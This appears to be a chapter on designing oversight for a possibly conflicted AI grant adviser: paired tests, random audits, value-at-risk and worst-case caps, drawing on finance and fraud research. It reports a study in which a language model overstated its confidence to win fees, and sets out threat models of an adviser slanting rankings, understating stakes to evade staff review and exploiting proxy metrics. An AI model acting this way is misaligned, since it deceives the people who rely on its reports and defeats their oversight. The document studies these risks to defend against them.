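Few AI developers give away grants of their own, so the foundation cannot copy this study directly. But it can have an AI adviser judge the same application twice with one fact changed, which is very hard to do with a human adviser. *The Effects of Conflicted Investment Advice on Retirement Savings* (US Council of Economic Advisers, 2015) describes a study that came close to this with people, in which Mullainathan and colleagues sent mystery shoppers on 284 visits to financial advisers. When shoppers brought a portfolio that chased recent winners, advisers suggested changing it in about 60% of cases. When shoppers brought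 a diversified portfolio with low fees, which by the usual advice needed no change, advisers suggested changing it in about 85% of cases. The changes they favoured tended to mean more transactions and higher fees.

The foundation would submit each test application in two versions, one that mentions the developer's software and one that mentions a competitor's. Suppose the adviser's rankings of near-identical applications differ with a standard deviation of 20 places, and the true tilt is four places. With the error rates used earlier, the test needs

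7.84 × (20/4)² = 196 pairs.

Waiting for the grants' results could take decades to expose a small tilt, and this test might take an afternoon.

The dollar value of four places depends on how the foundation uses the ranking. With a single cutoff, the tilt helps only customers who would have finished just below it, so it can change at most four grants a year. If the foundation divides its budget among 50 programmes, each with its own ranking and cutoff, the tilt can change up to 200. If each grant won this way brings in $20,000 of software sales, the developer gains up to $4 million a year. That is more than $3.0 million, the largest gain at which the developer would still choose honesty if every deception took ten years to come out.

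A paired test covers only the interest that the foundation thought to vary. It also assumes that the adviser treats a test application like a real one. The adviser may behave better when an application is obviously fake, so the foundation should make small changes to genuine applications and mix them in with the year's intake. The changed fact must also have no bearing on merit, and whether it does is debatable if the developer's software really is better.

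The foundation could also check whether the tilt grows with the money involved, so that customers who spend $100,000 a year on the developer's software rise further than customers who spend $5,000. In one of the studies the Council reviewed, Chalmers and Reuter found that a fund's share of clients' portfolios was 17.2 percentage points higher for every extra half a percentage point it paid in broker fees. A preference for good funds would not easily explain why the share rose with the fee.

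### Estimating the loss from a known conflict

Sometimes people know about a conflict of interest but not how much money it costs. Many American financial advisers earn more when a client buys one investment rather than another. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated that this conflict cost people with individual retirement accounts about $17 billion a year. It multiplied the yearly shortfall in returns by the amount of money affected.

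To estimate the shortfall, the Council started from a study by Christoffersen and colleagues, in which the average payment from a fund to certain advisers was associated with a yearly return 1.13 percentage points lower. It then considered three corrections. Payments might have fallen since the study period (1993 to 2009), which would lower the figure. The study left out the extra sales charge that the client pays, and including it would raise the figure. The study also measured only the first year after purchase, so the later effect could be larger or smaller. The Council settled on one percentage point. It counted as affected the $1.66 trillion held in these accounts in mutual funds with sales charges and variable annuity funds.

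Either factor could be quite different. Halving the shortfall gives a cost of $8.5 billion, and counting all advised retirement accounts ($3.26 trillion) gives $33 billion, almost four times as much.

Critics objected soon after the report came out. An article in Forbes, *An Inflated $17 Billion Talking Point From The DOL*, accused the Council of working towards a result that the government wanted for its new rules. Berkowitz, Comolli and Conroy of the consultancy NERA wrote a longer critique, arguing that the Council had ignored most of what brokers do for clients, such as getting them to plan for retirement at all. They said it had glossed over the limits of the studies it used, that badly timed trades might be the client's own idea, and that fund fees had fallen a good deal since 2000. They also complained that the Council could not weigh costs against benefits without proposing an alternative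 system. Another consultant, Panis (2015), replied to the NERA critique point by point in *Comments on a Review of a White House Report on Conflicted Investment Advice*.

Panis thought the last point misplaced, since the Council had set out only to measure the cost of the present system. He dismissed several others as possibilities without evidence. But he accepted that the report had left brokers' benefits out of its headline figure, and added that hardly anyone had measured them. Munnell, in *Conflicted Financial Advice Hurts IRA Investors*, defended the estimate with a case in which two funds track the same index and earn the same return before costs, but one pays the adviser a kickback out of the client's money. It is hard to see what the client gets for the difference in that case, but most comparisons are less clear-cut.

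Much of the dispute is about what clients would have done without an adviser. Foerster and colleagues found that advisers raised the share of risky assets in Canadian clients' portfolios by 40 percentage points. If risky assets earn 6% a year more than safe ones, clients gain 2.4% a year, the figure the NERA economists quoted. Panis answered that this was only the usual reward for taking more risk, and that after allowing for risk the same clients lost at least 2.5% a year. A client who would have left the money in cash may well be better off with the adviser, but one who would have bought the same mix of assets cheaply is worse off.

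The foundation has to make the same choice of comparison. Its adviser might divert a little money to the developer's customers and still produce a better ranking than the foundation's own staff. That is a reason to keep the adviser, but the cap depends on how much better the adviser would do if it were honest. The foundation should therefore compare grants in which the developer has an interest with similar grants in which the developer has none. If the first group receives $60 million a year and achieves 5% less per dollar, the foundation loses about $3 million a year. This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have done equally well, so it fails if the developer's customers tend to work in harder places.

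Even a perfect version of the Council's estimate would not show how much the advisers gain. The report does give one figure for this, from a government audit office. Certain advisers could earn $6,000 to $9,000 if a worker moved a pension into an individual account, and $50 to $100 if the worker left it where it was. When pay depends on the recommendation, the defection gain is the difference between the two fees, and anyone who can see the contract can calculate it. But the NERA economists pointed out that these figures came from an interview with one person in the industry, and Panis agreed that they were probably not typical. The foundation should ask for the developer's contracts with applicants.

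### Predicting late results from early ones

Comparing the grants requires results, and the crop-breeding programme will have none for ten years. Doctors with a similar problem use surrogates, such as blood pressure in place of later heart attacks. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty, Imbens and colleagues combine several early signs into one prediction of the long-term result.

The method uses two sets of data. The older set records both early signs and late outcomes, so it shows the average late outcome that followed each combination of signs. The newer set has only early signs. For each new case the researcher fills in the average from the older set, which is the surrogate index, and then computes

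estimated late effect = average index with the decision − average index without it.

In a Californian job-training experiment, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

The estimate needs early signs that capture every way the decision affects the late outcome, and the link between signs and outcomes must be the same in the new data as in the old. An adviser with an interest in the result can break both conditions without falsifying anything.

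Suppose that in past programmes, every 1,000 farmers who signed up by year two were followed by $100,000 of extra harvests by year ten. The adviser has this record and recommends a programme that signs up 4,000 farmers, for which the index predicts $400,000. The farmers sign up because the developer's sister company gives the seed away for two seasons. In year three it starts charging, most of them drop out, and the extra harvests come to $50,000. The sign-ups were real, and the index had been accurate for earlier programmes because nobody had chosen those programmes for their sign-ups. An adviser that searches hundreds of applications for a high index and a private benefit will find the cases in which the index is most wrong.

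The foundation can make this harder by choosing the signs after the ranking is in, or by keeping some of them secret. But an AI system that has read a great deal about charities could probably guess most of them. A better but slower check is to wait ten years for the oldest grants to mature, then compare predicted with actual results separately for grants that the adviser chose and grants that the staff chose. If the index overestimates results only for the adviser's grants, something is wrong with the adviser's choices.

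What the index estimates is the foundation's loss. The sister company's profit from the seed would need an estimate of its own.

### Estimating how much stays hidden

A foundation that has found three misleading recommendations does not know how many more there were. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) found a way to estimate how much fraud goes undetected at large American companies. About a fifth of these companies used Arthur Andersen as their auditor in 2001. Andersen collapsed after the scandal at its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine their books closely. Journalists and investors who bet on falling share prices were also examining these companies.

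The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. It counts misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the sudden scrutiny could not have deterred it. Then

detection probability = share of other companies caught / share of former Andersen clients caught.

If 1% of the other companies and 3% of the former clients are found to have cheated, ordinary scrutiny finds one fraud in three. Dyck and colleagues' best estimate of this share is 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two thirds of fraud goes undetected.

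The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies. Eight measures of fraud and its warning signs from 1998 to 2000 support this assumption. Dyck and colleagues also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. But for shareholder lawsuits, the repeat comparison used only 53 cases and would have missed a moderate difference.

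The calculation also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients, which is unlikely. If some stayed hidden, the true detection probability is below one third.

The detection probability depends on what counts as misconduct. It is 0.29 for securities fraud that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrected accounts, 0.47 for shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud and 0.52 for enforcement actions by the regulator. These are mostly allegations, since companies usually settle before a verdict. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales's *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2014), used the same collapse and put the probability at one quarter.

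The foundation can borrow the design but should not simply borrow the figure of one third, because companies keep accounts that an auditor can check and a ranking has nothing comparable. Suppose ordinary monitoring has found problems in 18 of 900 past grants, or 2%. The foundation picks another 100 at random, investigates them thoroughly and finds problems in ten. Ordinary monitoring then catches about one problem in five. Random selection satisfies the first assumption, but the investigators may still miss problems, so one in five is again an upper limit. Because ten cases are very few, the true share of problem grants could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, which puts the detection probability between about 11% and 41%.

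That range matters less than one might expect. With a ten-year lag, the earlier formula gives a cap of $1.5 million a year at the bottom of the range and $2.5 million at the top. An average can still hide a kind of deception that is never discovered, so the foundation should investigate rejected applications separately from funded ones.

### How many grants to audit

The thorough investigation in that example is a *random deep audit*. Outside experts read the whole application, speak to the applicant, trace its owners and suppliers, and judge the project without seeing the adviser's ranking. The foundation draws the sample after the ranking is final, so the adviser cannot know which grants will be audited and treat only those honestly.

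The sample size depends on how many rankings the adviser has corrupted. The table assumes 1,000 grants a year and an audit that always recognises a misleading recommendation.

| Misleading recommendations among 1,000 | Audits needed for a 95% chance of including at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 29 |
| 50 | 57 |
| 10 | 258 |
| 3 | 631 |
| 1 | 950 |

Random audits are good at finding widespread cheating but often miss a single valuable deception. An adviser that misleads the foundation only about the start-up, for $5 million, has a 90% chance of avoiding detection in a random sample of 100. To catch rare and valuable deceptions, the foundation has to combine random sampling with a full audit of every grant that looks as if it could lead to something much larger.

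Real audits also miss things. If the experts recognise only half of the misleading recommendations they examine, the foundation needs about 520 audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten. If there is only one misleading recommendation, the chance of catching it is 50% even if the foundation audits everything.

Small tilts are even harder to detect, because honest experts disagree. Suppose an expert's ranking of an application differs from an honest adviser's with a standard deviation of 150 places. The foundation would have to audit about 22,000 applications in each group to find a four-place tilt by comparing the developer's customers with other applicants. The paired test needed only 196 pairs, because it compared the adviser with itself, which removed most of the disagreement.

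Besides measuring the detection probability, audits raise it and shorten the lag. If the foundation audits 200 randomly chosen grants a year and finishes the audits within the year, a deception that involves one grant has a one in five chance of being detected after about a year instead of ten. The limit on the yearly gain then rises from $2.0 million to $7.6 million. It rises that far only if the auditors can tell a misleading ranking from an honest mistake reliably enough for the foundation to dismiss the adviser based on their findings.

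### Measuring a language model directly

All the human evidence concerns people who want money. It doesn't settle whether an AI system would slant its advice for the same reason. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) tests this with a language model. In the game, a user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to do it, which may fail. The agent first reports high or low confidence. It collects the fee whenever she delegates, even if it then fails, so its only reason to be honest is that she may stop using it.

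Arghal and colleagues prove that full honesty cannot last in the two-period version of this game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would put each failure down to bad luck, and the agent would lose nothing by making a false report. The foundation has the same problem. If good projects also fail, a failed grant is not evidence of a misleading ranking, so the foundation is more likely to discover a bad grant than a deception.

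In the main experiment, the researchers told the model its true chance of success, so it could not have honestly misjudged its own ability. They tested 100 combinations of how much the user trusted the agent's honesty and ability and how much the current fee mattered relative to the next one. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It also reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete, so it rarely understated its chances.

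The model responded to the value of its reputation, though imperfectly. It bluffed more when the present fee outweighed the risk to the next one, by about 12 percentage points where a single failure could lose it the user's trust and 16 where it could not. In the second situation, a calculating agent would bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 72%. It held back because it overestimated how fragile its reputation was, and because it put the chance that the user would accept a high report at 68% when she was certain to accept it. An overseer can't count on that restraint, since a model that predicted its user's behavior more accurately would presumably bluff more.

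The effect also appeared on real multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When asked directly, it reported an average confidence of 82% and got 73% right. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19 inside the game. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

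Arghal and colleagues then calculated that a user who takes such reports at face value loses 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to an honest agent instead of doing everything herself. A user who knows exactly how the agent distorts its reports recovers only 29% of that loss. She can't recover the other 71% because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones. A suspicious foundation would be in a similar position, since it could know that a ranking is biased without knowing what the honest ranking would have been.

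These percentages come from combining the model's measured behaviour with a formula for the user, so no real person lost anything. They also depend heavily on how capable the agents are. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user loses 36% of the possible gains when all the agents are of the more capable type. When none of them are, she loses 562%, which leaves her far worse off than if she had no agent.

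For the foundation, the experiment is evidence that a language model can misreport when misreporting earns a fee, even with no instruction to deceive, and that the prospect of future work restrains it only partly. It is not evidence about the size of any real gain, so multiplying a grant budget by 68% would not give a meaningful estimate. The researchers chose the fee and stated it in the model's instructions, whereas the foundation does not know what its adviser stands to gain. The simulated user also learned immediately whether each delegated task had succeeded.

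The foundation could run a similar test on its own adviser. It would describe a situation in which a false ranking benefits the developer, raise the stated benefit step by step from $10,000 to $50 million, and record where the rankings begin to change. This would show how large a stated gain the system resists, provided it does not recognise the test. To turn that figure into a cap, the foundation would still need an estimate of the real gain per dollar.

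### When the adviser rates its own stakes

A $200,000 cap on the stakes an adviser may decide gives little protection if the adviser also estimates the stakes. A foundation with 1,000 grants to consider might create this problem by asking the adviser which ones matter most, then following its ranking on ordinary grants and sending the important ones to staff. The adviser could get the start-up grant approved by rating it as routine. If it can make a $10 million stake look like a $200,000 one, the effective cap is $10 million.

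The adviser has an incentive to report low stakes because doing so lets it keep the decision, much as the agent in the Confidence Game had an incentive to report high confidence because doing so brought it work. Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope takes the severity of an action as given, so it has this weakness whenever the agent itself supplies the severity score.

The adviser could also overrate grants, marking hundreds of harmless ones as important so that the staff spend the year on them and have little time for anything else. Or it could send the staff exactly the cases it would have judged poorly. In the Confidence Game, the user learns about the agent's performance only when she delegates, so an agent that expects to fail can protect its record by getting her to turn it down.

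One partial remedy is an independent rater, either a person or an AI system from a developer with no share in the fee. The foundation can use two raters and go by the higher rating. If each overlooks one high-stakes grant in five and their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook the same grant only 4% of the time. Two AI systems that learned from similar text may well make the same mistakes, so that rate could be close to 20%. The adviser can still contribute if the foundation lets it raise a rating but never lower one. It then can't get a grant under the cap by lowering its rating, but it could still give the staff too many false alarms to check, so the foundation would have to limit how many ratings it may raise.

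Raters should finish rating the stakes of each grant before anyone sees the adviser's ranking, because a grant at the top of a persuasive list can start to look like a safe choice. The adviser should not see the ratings. If it did, it could look for grants whose stakes the raters had underestimated and recommend those. The recommended grants would then have higher stakes than their ratings suggest, even if the raters were right on average. To check for this, the foundation can have its auditors rate the stakes afresh in the deep audits and compare their ratings with the original ones for the grants that the adviser recommended.

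None of this helps when the stake depends on a fact that isn't in the application, such as the developer's shares in the start-up. If the foundation cannot identify an applicant's owners, it can treat that applicant as above the cap, but its staff would have more to read and many applicants who are hiding nothing would wait longer for a decision.

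## Setting the cap by value-at-risk

Even after a careful search for evidence, the foundation will have a range of estimates for the adviser's gain per dollar. For each misdirected dollar of grant money, the developer might gain ten cents from software sales or $25 from shares in the right start-up. Banks often use *value-at-risk* to turn such a range into a limit. The foundation would choose a probability, such as 99%, and set the cap so that the adviser's gain has that probability of staying within the permitted amount.

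### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The value-at-risk of an uncertain amount X, at a probability level a, is

VaR(a) = the smallest x for which P(X ≤ x) ≥ a.

At a = 99%, it marks the point where the worst 1% of cases begins. It carries no information about how bad those cases are. *Expected shortfall* adds that information by averaging over them:

ES(a) = 1/(1 − a) × ∫ VaR(u) du, for u from a to 1.

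When X varies smoothly, this is just the average of X in the cases beyond the value-at-risk.

Value-at-risk and expected shortfall can differ greatly. Suppose that five of the 1,000 grants would each bring the adviser $5 million and the other 995 would bring it nothing. For a grant picked at random, the 99% value-at-risk is zero, because 99.5% of grants bring nothing. The 99% expected shortfall is the average over the worst 1%, or ten grants. Five of those bring $5 million each and five bring nothing, so the average is $2.5 million.

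### From a range of gains to a cap

The permitted gain in this example is $2.0 million a year, which is the limit when one yearly deception in five comes to light after ten years. As before, k is the adviser's gain per dollar of stake, and the adviser could misdirect the whole stake. The rule is to choose the largest stake for which

P(k × stake ≤ $2.0 million) ≥ 99%,

which gives

cap = $2.0 million / VaR of k at 99%.

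A more cautious foundation would divide by the expected shortfall instead.

The foundation now needs a probability distribution for k. Suppose it chooses a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of k follows the bell curve. This is a natural choice for a quantity found by multiplying several uncertain factors, such as the number of new customers, the sales per customer and the profit margin. The distribution rules out negative values and allows occasional very large ones.

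Suppose the median of k is 0.2, so that the adviser is as likely to gain less than 20 cents per misdirected dollar as more. Suppose also that the standard deviation of the logarithm, written s, is 1. About two thirds of the probability then lies within a factor of 2.7 of the median, between 7 cents and 54 cents. The value-at-risk is

VaR(a) = 0.2 × e^(z·s),

where z is the point on the standard bell curve that matches the chosen level: 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. At 95% this gives 0.2 × e^1.645, or $1.04 per dollar, and a cap of $1.9 million.

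| Standard | Gain per dollar, s = 1 | Cap, s = 1 | Cap, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.20 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 95% value-at-risk | $1.04 | $1.9 million | $850,000 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $1.71 | $1.2 million | $370,000 |
| 99% value-at-risk | $2.05 | $1.0 million | $305,000 |
| 99.9% value-at-risk | $4.40 | $455,000 | $97,000 |

With s = 1, the foundation could leave 50 average grants to the adviser if it accepted 50% assurance, nine if it wanted 95% and four if it wanted 99%. The foundation has to choose the level by deciding how much risk of failure it will accept, because no fact about the adviser determines it.

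A bank that measures its daily trading risk at 99% expects its losses to exceed that figure on about one day in a hundred. But the gain per dollar may be a fixed feature of the developer's business that the foundation doesn't know. If so, a 99% cap leaves a 1% chance that misleading the foundation would be profitable in every year.

Expected shortfall is the more cautious measure, but the extra caution matters much less for a deterrence cap than for a loss cap. An adviser that gains $2.1 million by misleading the foundation has the same reason to do it as one that gains $20 million, since both gains exceed the limit. A deterrence cap therefore depends on the probability of crossing the limit, which value-at-risk captures. A loss cap must also account for the size of the excess, because a foundation that can absorb a loss of $4 million may not survive a loss of $40 million.

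### The part of the distribution that nobody has seen

Raising s from 1 to 1.5 leaves the median gain at 20 cents but cuts the 99% cap by more than two thirds. The foundation would need good evidence to choose between the two values and is unlikely to have any.

Suppose it somehow learned the exact gain from 20 past deceptions and estimated s as 1. The 95% confidence interval for the true value would still run from about 0.76 to 1.46, and the 99% cap could be anything from $1.7 million to $335,000. Even this is optimistic, because the sample includes only deceptions that somebody discovered. If advisers take more trouble to hide their most valuable deceptions, the sample will make large gains look rarer than they are.

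More data of the same kind would narrow the interval for s but do little to show whether the lognormal shape holds for very large gains. Suppose the shape fits perfectly up to the 95% level of $1.04, and beyond that the chance of exceeding any given gain halves each time the gain doubles. The 95% cap is still $1.9 million, but the 99% cap falls from $1.0 million to about $390,000. The expected shortfall becomes infinite because very large gains don't become rare quickly enough for the average to be finite, so a rule based on it would allow no stake at all.

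The two versions agree on 95% of cases, so a sample of 20 known gains would contain, on average, one case where they differ. The foundation's choice of curve therefore largely determines the cap, and the foundation has to choose without evidence that could show the choice to be wrong.

### An adviser that chooses where to mislead

The calculation so far treats k as a random draw, but an adviser that ranks 1,000 applications can look for the one that benefits it most.

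Suppose each application offers a separate opportunity with its own k, drawn independently from the lognormal distribution with s = 1. Any given opportunity has a 1% chance of lying beyond the 99% level. Among 100 of them, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%.

To be 95% sure that even the best of n opportunities stays within the permitted gain, the foundation must hold each one to the level 0.95^(1/n). For 1,000 opportunities, that level is 99.995%, which corresponds to z = 3.88 and a gain of $9.73 per dollar.

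| Opportunities to choose from | Chance that at least one exceeds the 99% level | Cap for 95% assurance, s = 1 | Cap for 95% assurance, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $1.9 million | $850,000 |
| 10 | 10% | $770,000 | $210,000 |
| 100 | 63% | $375,000 | $73,000 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | $206,000 | $29,000 |

The caps are set for the case where the adviser puts the whole stake into its best opportunity. With 1,000 applications, the foundation could let the adviser decide one average grant a year if s = 1, but not even one if s = 1.5.

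Letting the adviser decide fewer grants does not solve this problem. The cap limits how much money it can misdirect, but an adviser that may award only one grant can still give it to any of the 1,000 applicants.

This calculation assumes that the opportunities are independent. If they instead tend to be good or bad together, perhaps because they all depend on the same software business, the adviser has less real choice and the cap could be higher. No pattern of dependence could push the cap much below $206,000, because the chance that at least one opportunity exceeds a given level is never more than the sum of the separate chances. That figure still depends on the lognormal curve being right at the 99.995% level, where there is even less evidence than at 99%.

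Terrorism analysts have argued about the same problem. The US Department of Homeland Security estimated the risk of an attack by multiplying the probability of the attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the damage if it does. Engineers use similar calculations for nuclear reactor accidents. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that attacks differ from reactor accidents because an attacker may study the analysis before acting.

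In one hypothetical case, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. He carries out the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he knew it. The foundation would have the same problem if the developer learned which kinds of grant it considered risky.

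Keeping the analysis secret does not remove the difficulty, as Brown and Cox show with a second example. An attacker can choose attack A, which has a 30% chance of success, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one of them, reducing the deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the deaths from either to 200,000. B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so a defender using an ordinary analysis would protect heavily against B.

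But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he then attempts it. Otherwise he turns to A. Compared with no protection, heavy protection against B saves

0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

on average, while light protection against both saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The defender's original probabilities were correct given what the defender knew. They led to the worse decision because the attacker would act on information the defender didn't have. Expected deaths are 180,000 under the recommended plan and 144,000 under the alternative.

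A record of past attacks can mislead in the same way. In another invented example from Brown and Cox, 46% of past attacks of type A succeeded and only 11% of type B, so A looks like the more urgent threat. But well-trained attackers had mostly used A and poorly trained ones B. Within each group, B succeeded about twice as often as A. If the defender strengthens its protection against A and the attackers switch to B, their success rate will roughly double. The foundation's list of past deceptions would have the same weakness, because it would reflect what earlier advisers chose and might be a poor guide to the best opportunity open to the next one.

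A critic of the paper suggested asking intelligence analysts to allow for what terrorists know. Brown and Cox replied that this may be worse than useless when the attacker knows things the analysts do not. They recommended choosing the defence that does best under the least favourable probabilities consistent with the defender's knowledge. For the foundation, this would mean replacing the single distribution for k with something closer to a worst-case method.

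### How well the adviser knows its own gains

The objection assumes that the adviser can tell which opportunity is best, but the adviser may be nearly as uncertain as the foundation. For example, the developer might expect a grant to bring in new software customers and then find that the charity spends the money on vehicles. An adviser that picks the most promising of 1,000 opportunities will also tend to pick one it has overestimated.

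Brown and Cox's example also supports this reply. Suppose the attacker's research can only move B's chance of success to 40% or 80%, and A's to 25% or 35%. B remains the better choice whatever he learns, so the ordinary analysis gives the right advice. Heavy protection against B then leaves 60,000 expected deaths, less than half the number under the best defence against an attacker who could find out whether B would work.

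The foundation can include the adviser's uncertainty in its calculation. Let r² be the share of the variation in the logarithm of k that the adviser can foresee, and suppose the adviser cares only about its average gain. With s = 1, the best-looking of its 1,000 opportunities then has an expected gain per dollar that stays, with 95% probability, below

0.2 × e^(3.88·r + (1 − r²)/2).

The term in r is the advantage of choosing. The other term is there because an opportunity of uncertain value may still turn out very well.

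| Share of the variation the adviser can foresee | Expected gain per dollar from its best choice | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.33 | $6.1 million |
| A quarter | $2.03 | $990,000 |
| Half | $4.00 | $500,000 |
| All | $9.73 | $206,000 |

An adviser that can foresee nothing is in effect choosing at random, and the foundation could let it decide 30 average grants. If it can foresee even a quarter of the variation, the cap falls to four grants. The reply therefore makes much difference only if the adviser knows very little about its own interests.

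That seems unlikely here. The developer knows who its customers are, what they spend and which companies it owns shares in. The AI system has read every application. Without information about the developer's shareholdings, the system can't use them to choose, so the foundation gains something by requiring the developer to withhold such information from it. But the foundation would struggle to verify this, and the system might guess a good deal from public sources.

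### Who controls the calculation

Even with good data, a value-at-risk limit can fail because the people it restrains help decide how the risk is measured. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose payouts depend on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trader in its London office had built positions so large that others in the market called him the London Whale.

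A US Senate subcommittee investigated the losses and published a report in 2013. In January 2012, the trading pushed measured value-at-risk above the bank's limits. At the end of that month, the bank introduced a new model for the unit, which roughly halved the measured risk. The traders kept adding to their positions, and the large losses followed.

JPMorgan could at least compare its model with market prices every day, but the foundation could make no such comparison. If its analysts changed s from 1.5 to 1, they would more than triple the 99% cap, and it might take decades to show that they were wrong. They would also be under pressure to make the change, because a higher cap means fewer applications for the staff to read.

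The foundation should therefore fix the distribution before the adviser starts work, and the developer should have no part in choosing it. If a change proposed later would raise the cap, the foundation can run both the old and new calculations for a year and use the lower result during that time. Such a delay would have mattered at JPMorgan, which introduced its new model just as the traders needed more room under their risk limit.

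### Why bank regulators dropped their own version

Bank regulators spent years trying to apply this kind of calculation to *operational risk*, which is much closer to the foundation's problem. This is the risk of loss from failures by people, processes or systems, or from outside events, including fraud by employees, kickbacks, and advice that doesn't suit the client. Banks need capital, meaning money from shareholders and similar sources, to absorb these losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards, used to let banks work out how much capital they needed with their own models if their supervisors approved.

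The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* required a bank's estimate to meet a standard comparable to 99.9% over one year, so that losses would exceed it in only one year in a thousand. The bank needed at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopted the method. It also had to use data from other banks, expert scenarios, and information about its business and internal controls. The paper noted that estimates based mainly on loss data could be unreliable where very large losses were possible and the bank had seen few losses, and that scenarios might then need more weight.

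The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to abolish these models because they were complex and banks built them so differently that the results were hard to compare, which had weakened confidence in the capital figures. *Finalising Basel III* (2017) confirmed the decision and gave reasons more relevant to the foundation. Some banks had held too little capital to cover their operational losses in the financial crisis. The sources of these losses, including fines for misconduct, were hard to predict with internal models. Banks also had an incentive to make their risks look small when their own models set their capital requirements.

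The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, in force in the international standards since January 2023, replaces the models with a formula based mainly on size. It starts from a measure of the bank's business taken from its financial statements. The charge is 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that. A bank with a measure of €10 billion would start with

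0.12 × €1 billion + 0.15 × €9 billion = €1.47 billion.

For all but the smallest banks, the formula then adjusts this amount using the bank's average annual losses over ten years. For the bank in this example, the adjustment would raise the requirement if those losses averaged more than €98 million a year and reduce it if they averaged less. National supervisors may switch the adjustment off, so that the requirement depends only on the bank's size.

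The formula is cruder than a good model would be, but it is harder to manipulate. People can still disagree about what belongs in the measure of size. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026), the Committee was still clarifying in March 2026 how to treat rental income from investment properties. Because anyone can look up the rent, that disagreement is much easier to settle than one about the shape of a distribution beyond its 99.9% level.

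The foundation could copy the approach by setting the cap at, say, 1% of its grant budget, or $2 million, but it could not rely on this to deter the adviser. The Committee wanted banks to hold enough capital to absorb their losses, so its formula is closer to a loss cap than to a deterrence cap. A $2 million cap does not depend on whether the adviser gains ten cents or $25 on the dollar. The adjustment for past losses would not help either, because a foundation that follows a misleading ranking may never have anything to record, whereas a bank has to record a fine it pays.

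### Where value-at-risk still helps

Banks still had uses for the old models after the Basel change. *Finalising Basel III* kept internal models for some kinds of lending, but set a floor on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, which determine its minimum capital, at 72.5% of the figure that the standard methods give. *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reported that banks would also reuse their operational-risk models for the part of the rules in which supervisors review each bank's own view of its risks.

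A foundation could use value-at-risk in a similar way. It could start from a simple cap based on figures that anyone can check, then let the value-at-risk calculation lower the cap by any amount but raise it only within a strict limit. An error that makes the adviser's gain look small would then do limited damage. The calculation also shows which assumptions are worth investigating. In this example, finding out how much the adviser knows about its own gains could change the cap by a factor of 30, so the foundation should probably investigate that before refining its estimate of the median.

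Value-at-risk also works well for honest mistakes, because they aren't chosen to do the most damage. Suppose experience shows that one in ten of the grants recommended by an honest adviser fails completely, and that the failures are independent. If the foundation leaves 100 average grants to this adviser, there is a 99.9% chance that no more than 20 will fail. The loss would then stay within the $4 million that the foundation can write off, although the total stake is $20 million. A loss cap for an adviser that might misdirect every dollar would allow only 20 grants. To allow 100, the foundation needs good reason to believe that the adviser is honest. The failures must also be independent, and an AI system that misunderstands malaria projects might well get all of them wrong.

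The foundation can also narrow the choice it gives a suspect adviser. It could draw ten of the 1,000 applications at random, let the adviser award grants only among those ten, and leave the other applications to its staff. The adviser then has ten opportunities instead of 1,000, which raises the cap from $206,000 to $770,000 with s = 1, or from one average grant to three. The draw has to be outside the adviser's control. The developer could still get more of its customers into the ten by encouraging hundreds of them to apply.

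## Setting the cap by the worst case

A value-at-risk cap depends on how likely a very large gain is, and the foundation has almost no evidence about that. It can instead base the cap on how much it could lose if the adviser made the worst recommendations possible. That loss depends mostly on how much the adviser can influence, which the foundation controls.

The foundation first lists everything the advice can change, including decisions that its staff make after reading the ranking. It then works out the worst result for each item, assuming that the adviser always picks the most damaging option. Finally, it adds up these results and compares the total with what it can bear. If the total is too high, it reduces what the advice can change and repeats the calculation.

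Setting the cap this way doesn't use probabilities, so a disaster with a one in ten chance counts the same as one with a one in a billion chance. This is stricter than the standard Brown and Cox recommended for terrorism, which uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. The two standards are the same only when the defender knows nothing about the probabilities.

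### A hospital that cannot tell friend from foe

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) works out such a bound for a medical decision. A hospital is considering a risky treatment. It knows from past data what share of patients the treatment would help, but not which ones. Each patient counts as +1 if they need the treatment and get it, −1 if they get it without needing it, and 0 if they are not treated.

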